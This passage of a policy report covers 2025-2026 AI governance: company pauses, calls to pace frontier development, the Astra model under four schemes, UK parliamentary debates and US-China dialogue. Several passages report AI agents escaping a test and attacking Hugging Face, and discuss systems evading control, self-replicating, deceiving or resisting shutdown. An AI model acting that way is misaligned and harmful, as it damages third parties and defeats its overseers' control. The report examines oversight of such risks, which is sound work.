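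The American government also imposed delays. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. Officials were responding to what the models could do, but they acted under trade rules and without an agreed danger threshold.

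Scholefield and colleagues had suspected that people would respond only to concrete harm. Events in the summer of 2026 partly support this view, because an incident led to pauses that no company policy had called for. The written threshold still gave OpenAI a reason to announce a worrying result within a day, before the model had hurt anyone, and to stop work that it might otherwise have continued.

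### A letter asks for brakes

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI progress deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Their main concern was automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI. The letter had 1,224 signatures when the blogger thezvi endorsed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and more than 1,300 by September.

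The signatories wanted the means to slow down later. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. This is only part of an evidence-triggered position, because the letter names no finding that would lead anyone to use those means. This omission probably helped so many people from rival companies to sign the letter.

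They also had a practical reason to address a government. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. Anthropic had made much the same argument in February when it dropped its pledge.

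A trigger for automated AI development would be hard to agree on. In their policies, the two companies measure it differently:

| Company | Sign that AI has greatly accelerated AI research |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025), Critical level | A new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months, or an AI agent becomes a superhuman research scientist |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year |

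Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, while OpenAI's first measure is a fivefold increase. The companies use different baseline periods, but a model could easily reach one threshold without reaching the other. OpenAI's first measure would give a late warning, as its framework acknowledges, because the acceleration would have to last for months before it counted.

### Amodei asks to slow down now

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Three years earlier, he had co-written the proposal for an expert panel that would at first only find facts.

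He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. The July incident had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents could cause a catastrophe if it behaved as badly. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

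Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that period could hardly deceive anyone or act independently, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later models. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 researchers could study real misbehaviour, and he believed that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

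This is a good argument for waiting until models are worth studying, but it is less helpful for deciding when to stop, because Amodei had not said beforehand what would change his mind. He looked at what had happened and then chose a policy, as an evidence-first government would.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and wanted tighter controls on chips, according to The Indian Express'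 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The newspaper noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed that frontier AI development needed to be paced.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. By then Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators. Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

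Anthropic also made a small promise of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research to improve future ones. This resembles an if-then commitment, but any advance in capability triggers it, and the response is a fixed wait. Under its terms, the wait does not get longer if the tests go badly. Two weeks might be enough to notice an obvious problem, but laboratory trials like those discussed earlier take months.

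Critics quickly said this was too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the proposal to driving slightly more slowly through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. He assumed for the sake of argument that only six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from much more powerful AI, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

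Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, made a more specific objection. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so the United States could not do it alone. He wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and the United States to then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, development would resume as slowly as competition allowed.

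The dispute depends largely on how long the safety research will take. The United States might be able to use its lead for this research if Amodei is right that a year or two would help a great deal, but if Lifland is right, a domestic slowdown would end before the research was finished. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi raised the further problem that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety encourages others to race towards more powerful AI. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

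### Analysis: Astra under four other schemes

None of the four schemes described earlier governed Astra, so what each would have required is a matter of interpretation. The table depends on OpenAI's account of the model being accurate.

| Scheme | Who would judge | Further development | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie scheme | OpenAI, perhaps with an outside team | Stops if OpenAI cannot secure the weights | Waits until testers fail to defeat the protections |
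| Venice framework | A national authority, perhaps with independent experts | Authority could stop it until a safety case convinces | Needs a convincing safety case |
| Conditional treaty | AI safety institutes | States pause it if the institutes find the risk unacceptable | Presumably waits for the pause to end |
| British approach, 2023–24 | A public institute, which tests but does not approve | Continues | OpenAI decides |

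Astra fits one of the six tripwires in Karnofsky's Carnegie paper fairly well, the ability to dramatically speed up the discovery of serious software flaws. Karnofsky was concerned that most use of this ability might be defensive, and OpenAI's decision to give the advanced tools first to selected testers, and then to people doing defensive work, is consistent with that concern.

If the protections followed his weapons example, a dedicated team would have to try and fail to break them before the release. On 1 September OpenAI was still running a new round of such attacks, so it would have had to wait for the results. It would also have needed strong security for the weights from the moment the model existed. OpenAI had treated a model as High in cybersecurity since February, which gave it about six months' warning, yet it was still strengthening its protection of the weights in August. A strict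 reader would say OpenAI should have delayed the training.

**Venice.** The scientists' red line forbids systems able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. Whether Astra crossed it depends on whether "able" refers to what a model can do with or without its protections, which the scientists didn't settle. If protections don't count, Astra was probably over the line or very close to it, and better refusals would not help. If they do, OpenAI could try to prove in a safety case that the danger was contained.

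On either reading, OpenAI would have had to convince a public authority. The authority would probably have started asking in February, because the High rating works much like an early-warning threshold. The group's 2026 London declaration would have been easier to apply. Under it, Astra would have been tested against a cyber threshold before release, and OpenAI would have delayed the release if defenders needed time.

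Under the conditional treaty, OpenAI's own rating would not have triggered a pause. The institutes would already have been examining Astra during training and would have had to decide whether its risk was unacceptable. On 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, the institutes might well have been worried but unsure, and the treaty's provisions don't specify what happens in that case.

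The July incident would also have been relevant to the audit, even though Astra had no part in it, because auditors would have examined OpenAI's procedures and safety culture. If the institutes had found against Astra, the pause would have applied to that model. The institutes would then have needed to decide whether its future versions, for which OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, counted as the same model or a new one.

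**Britain.** Under the approach of 2023 and 2024, the institute would have tested Astra if OpenAI gave it access, and told ministers and the company what it found. OpenAI could still have released the model on the day it had planned. The rating would have been evidence that existing protections were inadequate, which was the first of the British government's five conditions for a law. But ministers also had to doubt that companies would act voluntarily, and OpenAI's decision to delay the model would have given them a reason not to legislate.

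## Governments choose testing and dialogue, 2025–2026

OpenAI decided for itself what to do about Astra, because neither the British nor the American government had specified what should happen when a company builds such a model. British ministers had promised binding rules in 2024 but then postponed them. The American government opposed international limits altogether, and China supported global governance in its official statements without agreeing to slow its own developers. All three governments preferred testing and dialogue over rules with consequences, though for different reasons.

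### Britain after the Paris summit

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and refused to sign the statement from the AI summit in Paris. Sixty countries signed it, as the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones later reminded ministers (Hansard, 2026). The government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. The statement set no thresholds for dangerous models, so Britain gave up little protection by refusing. But much of Britain's influence had come from getting other countries to agree, and after hosting the first summit, it was now outside the agreement reached at the third.

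The institute continued testing. In December 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, answered a written question about the risks of superintelligent AI. In her answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she wrote that the institute's role was "to build an evidence base" so that the government could understand those risks. She mentioned chemical and biological weapons and the loss of control over autonomous systems, but not bias or other harms to society, which had been in the institute's original plans.

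The evidence at that point was mixed. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, experts agreed that AI systems could not yet undermine human control. But the institute had just reported that some of the abilities a system would need to evade control were improving.

### The Lords debate a moratorium

On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the UK government what plans it had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, had helped him prepare. He argued that AI companies were explicitly aiming for superintelligence and that each felt forced by its competitors to go faster. He said that even the great military powers had no interest in losing control of their own weapons and infrastructure, and that countries had agreed arms treaties in equally tense times.

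Hunt borrowed one of his precedents, embryo research, from the Conservative peer Baroness Harding. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to examine the ethics of the field. Her committee proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when they could keep one alive for only two days. Britain set its limit well before anyone could reach it, and Harding thought the framework had given British researchers a competitive advantage.

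This is good support for fixing a limit early but weaker support for a moratorium. Warnock's rule let research continue up to a stated point, so it resembles a red line more than a halt. Scientists can also count an embryo's age in days, but nobody has an equally simple measure of how close a model is to superintelligence.

Ten members spoke before the minister did, and about half of them wanted a moratorium or a prohibition. Lord Strasburger called it "our only hope" and said nobody in aviation or nuclear power would tolerate even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. The Bishop of Hereford wanted a halt until developers could build machines with something like wisdom and be sure of shutting them down. Baroness Foster accused the government of a "wait and see" approach and compared it to governments' failure to act on social media until it had done damage.

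Clement-Jones cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as proof that countries can agree quickly on a universal threat. He said every country had signed it within two years. In fact, the last countries ratified it only in 2009, though the largest producers of the harmful chemicals joined early. Early agreement among a few large producers would also matter most for AI.

The opponents mostly accepted that superintelligence was dangerous but doubted that a moratorium was workable. Lord Tarassenko, who had talked to people at the institute, thought it would be unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Trump was president. Lord Markham, also a Conservative, said that superintelligence would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, and that the first to build it would probably win everything.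 He feared a one-sided moratorium that left North Korea or al-Qaeda free to continue.

Markham only partly answers Hunt, who had asked for an international agreement. His objection also depends on how much computing power superintelligence requires. A training run at the scale of the leading companies would be hard to hide, so Markham's worry becomes serious mainly if better algorithms let small groups do what only the largest companies can do now.

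Several speakers also quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in Davos the week before that he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. His support depended on others' agreement rather than on any test result.

Some of the doubters made proposals closer to the evidence-triggered position. Neville-Jones wanted to require companies to report what they were doing with AI and submit to audits, so that Britain could "organise before we have to engage in expensive recovery". Tarassenko wanted ministers to consult on giving the institute legal powers, including the power to make companies open their models to testing. Neither named a finding that should stop a developer.

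### The ministers' case

Lloyd, answering for the government, said nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, 10 or 20 years, and that Britain needed "evidence-based foresight" to guide its actions. She said existing regulators would supervise most AI at the point of use because they understood the risks in their sectors. She added that the government was prepared to do more, but she would not speculate about legislation.

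Her main evidence that the approach worked was the institute. It had tested more than 30 models, and companies had used its findings to strengthen their safeguards. It passed evidence on the most serious risks to the Home Office and the national cyber security agency, and ran a £15 million fund for alignment research. Since December 2025 it had coordinated the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members work together on the science of testing models and include the United States, the European Union, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. China is not a member, so the network cannot by itself get the two leading AI powers to accept the same test result.

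Lloyd also argued from national advantage, saying that Britain's security depended on "our being competitive in an AI-enabled world" and that it mattered who built the models and the data centres. The government was putting more than £500 million into a unit that helps British AI start-ups. She presented this as part of keeping the country safe, much as Sunak had in 2023. She has a point, because a country that builds nothing will have little say over the technology. But the same reasoning gives ministers a motive to avoid any rule that might send a developer elsewhere.

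The weakest part of her case was its reliance on regulating AI at the point of use. Three days earlier, when Hunt asked about superintelligence at question time, Lloyd had said that the government wanted to regulate the vast majority of AI this way, according to Hansard. This approach works well for a medical device or a credit check, but it does little about a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face that July.

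The peers returned to the subject in early February, and a minister called the government's approach "proactive" and "evidence-led". The minister said the institute was testing frontier models "against clear red lines, including autonomous self-replication and deception" (Westminster Brief, 2026). This went further than the institute's founding paper, which had ruled out pass/fail tests. If the institute does test against red lines, Britain has the "if" of an if-then commitment, but the minister did not explain what the government would do if a model crossed one.

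The minister also said the institute had conducted more than 30 such tests in the last couple of months. Lloyd had spoken of more than 30 models and given no period. The two figures may describe the same work. Either figure is good evidence that the institute is busy, but neither measures how often a result delayed a release.

British policy therefore still put evidence first, and that evidence depended on the companies' goodwill. Later in 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If so, the institute could not examine a model it presumably wanted to see.

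### Des Browne and the bill to ban superintelligence

Des Browne, a former defence secretary, thinks no amount of voluntary testing would be enough. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary that the defence research institute RUSI published in 2026, he compares the danger to nuclear war. A nuclear weapon is an instrument, he writes, whereas a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being turned off, so a state that built one would be handing control to the system itself.

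Browne also recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Nobody has done such a calculation for superintelligence, and the scientists he cites say they know of no way to control it. His argument puts the burden of proof on the developers, as the Venice scientists did for models above a threshold.

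Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. He argues that no state gains from a technology nobody can control. This may be true of the finished system, but governments compete over the steps toward it, and each step can be very useful. A British ban would also reach few of the leading developers, although Google DeepMind is based in London. The ban would serve mainly as an example to other countries, and it is hard to know how many would follow.

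In September 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill along these lines that ControlAI had drafted. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence by its effects, covering any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around human authorities.

This spares Parliament a debate about what intelligence is, but somebody has to find out whether a system can overpower the authorities before it does so. To address this, the bill would have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to such a system. In effect, the bill contains a red line and something like an early-warning level below it, although the ban itself would apply from the start.

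The bill is unlikely to become law. Its second reading was due on 13 November, but the government did not support it, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that bills from individual MPs rarely pass. The government had also rejected a "kill switch" to turn off an AI model in an emergency. The commentary argues that such a switch would work only if countries agreed when and how to use it. That is true of models running in several countries, but a purely British power could still shut down a model in British data centres, which would have given ministers at least one response.

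### Two committees ask for legal powers

Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for an AI law and a single regulator on 14 September 2026. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on harms that are already happening, so the committee's case for a law does not depend on a forecast of superintelligence. These harms include sexual deepfakes, face recognition in public places without people's consent, and the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

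The committee's complaint about enforcement also applies to frontier models. According to its press summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, regulators cannot test an AI system before its release or stop a release they think too dangerous, and the institute has no statutory power. The members also want Britain to seek to join international agreements on AI safety, which it declined to do in Paris.

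The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs, came much closer to the evidence-triggered position on 18 November. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), it found ten gaps in Britain's protections against dangerous AI. Most of them match questions that any designer of an evidence-triggered scheme has to answer.

| Question | What Britain lacks, according to the committee |
|---|---|
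| What counts as evidence of danger? | Definitions of acceptable harm and thresholds for risk |
| Who judges it? | A legal right of access to models, and independent checks on companies' safety claims |
| What response follows? | A power to restrict or halt deployment |
| What must exist beforehand? | Mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and controls on models that companies train and run internally |

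The remaining gaps concern evidence of safety before a release, safeguards for irreversible releases, and compensation for victims. The MPs also noticed, as Astra had pointed out, that current arrangements do not guarantee that anyone will act if the institute and a company disagree about how dangerous a model is.

Their remedy would give Britain thresholds and a power to stop a developer. It might still not be an if-then commitment, because the committee wants a government accountable to Parliament to make the final decisions about risk. Crossing a threshold could then allow ministers to act without requiring them to. That is defensible in a democracy, but it leaves companies less sure of what will happen to them and gives their lobbyists a reason to keep arguing after a bad result.

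### The United States prefers a voluntary accord

American officials rejected global governance of AI at the United Nations in 2025, and Kratsios repeated the message in New Delhi some months later. Trump has been blunter about controls in general, writing in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). This leaves one person to judge the danger and decide the response, and other countries could hardly plan around it.

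The administration did accept a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Trump signed a White House accord on superintelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord may produce some evidence, but it is legally unenforceable, so a company that gets a bad report from its auditor can still release its model.

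The federal government also has its own testing body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is about $10 million a year, an eighth of what Britain spends on its institute, according to AP. The United States has far more frontier developers to examine, so the gap in capacity is larger than the gap in budgets.

Some members of Congress want much stricter rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, with a broader moratorium on AI development until the country has safety regulations. Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for an urgent pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to the American state broadcaster VOA. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people staying in control of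 a system a thousand times smarter than they are. Neither proposal has the president's support.

### The American–Chinese channel, step by step

China's official position is more favorable to international rules. Its 2025 action plan and Xi's speech of July 2026 supported emergency response and early-warning systems. But China has not offered to slow its AI development. It has a strong reason not to, because the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and a joint slowdown could leave Chinese companies behind for longer.

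American officials think about their relative position too. In June 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as the headline of Seth's report for the South China Morning Post (2026) puts it. The two governments nevertheless began to build something together that autumn:

1. **September, Washington.** At a summit in the White House, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call it "super intelligence". The White House said that the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
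2. **10 November, New York.** Bessent described the plan in a speech. Each side would alert the other directly to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
3. **19 November, Shenzhen.** Trump and Xi met for about an hour during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Chinese account of the talks promised greater cooperation on AI, and the Americans did not immediately publish one, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes.
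4. **After the summit.** Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that it should not carry out major military actions autonomously. No written statement contains this, according to VOA.

The incident channel is probably the most useful part. If American AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and attacked a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the American government. A quick call could prevent a dangerous reaction, which seems to be what Bessent meant when he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The call would work only if the American government knew what had happened, which depends on how soon the company noticed and reported it. Neither side has published a definition of a serious incident, so each can decide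 when to call.

The two countries would compare how they test models, but Bessent did not promise that either would share its results. Comparing methods could still be the first step towards a common threshold, although both governments may withhold their most revealing tests, especially in cybersecurity.

The arrangement does not limit what either country may build. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The channel and the dialogue therefore gather and share evidence, but neither triggers a response.

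The understanding on military AI is closer to a red line, because it would forbid something outright regardless of test results. But it is a spoken promise that only one side has described in detail. Xi told Trump in more general terms that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Nobody has explained how one army would check the other, or which actions count as major.

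Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that he supports the idea because commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's advice. He thinks researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and wants them to do "this homework before paying a terrible price". Any threshold that soldiers could apply would require such scenarios.

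It is unclear whether the dialogue met as planned. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance it, and the presidents discussed AI there. But neither government is known to have announced a separate session, or any decision from one, by the end of November.

The summit also showed that other disputes could easily get in the way. In the days before it, the American government had tightened chip restrictions and China had threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, a consultant, who expected the two sides to make progress first on easier subjects such as farm trade. Bessent said afterwards that the chip restrictions would stay. An alert system can survive such disputes, because both countries need it most when relations are bad. A shared limit on development would be harder to sustain,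 since each country would suspect the other of using it to catch up or stay ahead.

### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

The broadest efforts are at the United Nations, where the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel assesses research for governments but may not prescribe policy. The Dialogue gives all member states, including the many that were not at Bletchley, a place to discuss AI governance. Both cover only non-military uses of AI.

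The panel gathers evidence, much like Bengio's report and the group of experts that Suleyman and colleagues proposed in 2023. The Dialogue may help states form a common view of that evidence. Neither can bind a state or a developer, so a government can easily join both without deciding what it would do about a dangerous model.

In the January debate, Lloyd listed the two bodies and the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI among the international projects that Britain had helped to shape. Unlike the two bodies, the convention creates legal duties. States that ratify it must ensure AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, manage its risks and offer remedies. These duties apply whether or not a model passes any threshold, so the convention is a baseline rather than a trigger. When Clement-Jones asked in February when Britain would ratify it, the minister spoke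 of British leadership and gave no date.

### Burnham draws a line

The British position shifted on 30 November 2026. Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asks nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems.

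Burnham relied on a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before, which the government published the same afternoon. The institute's staff wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In 2023 the government had hoped that the institute would provide early warning of serious risks. The letter was such a warning, but it had no threshold or agreed response attached.

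Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI based on four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
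- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third would produce evidence. The first could become a red line if someone turned it into a test, since a system that nobody can correct would plainly violate it. None of the four specifies what a government should do when a developer falls short. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and these may partly address that omission.

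The prime minister acted before the evidence was strong, which ministers had been unwilling to do in January. But he used the warning to open negotiations, and new models could still be released during the talks. He accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, yet the measures his office announced did not include the powers that two parliamentary committees had requested. They did include £500 million for testing frontier models, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils; a review of the government's own security; and a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

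A cyberattack the previous week probably moved Burnham too, along with the letter. It had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI. Tom Ough, a journalist quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get the prime minister "truly exercised" about the subject. Concrete harm seems to have mattered here, as with the companies' pauses that summer.

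Burnham will need Trump's agreement for the compact, because the G20 works by consensus. MPs on the business committee have opened an inquiry into a more ambitious goal, a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, and asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure one.
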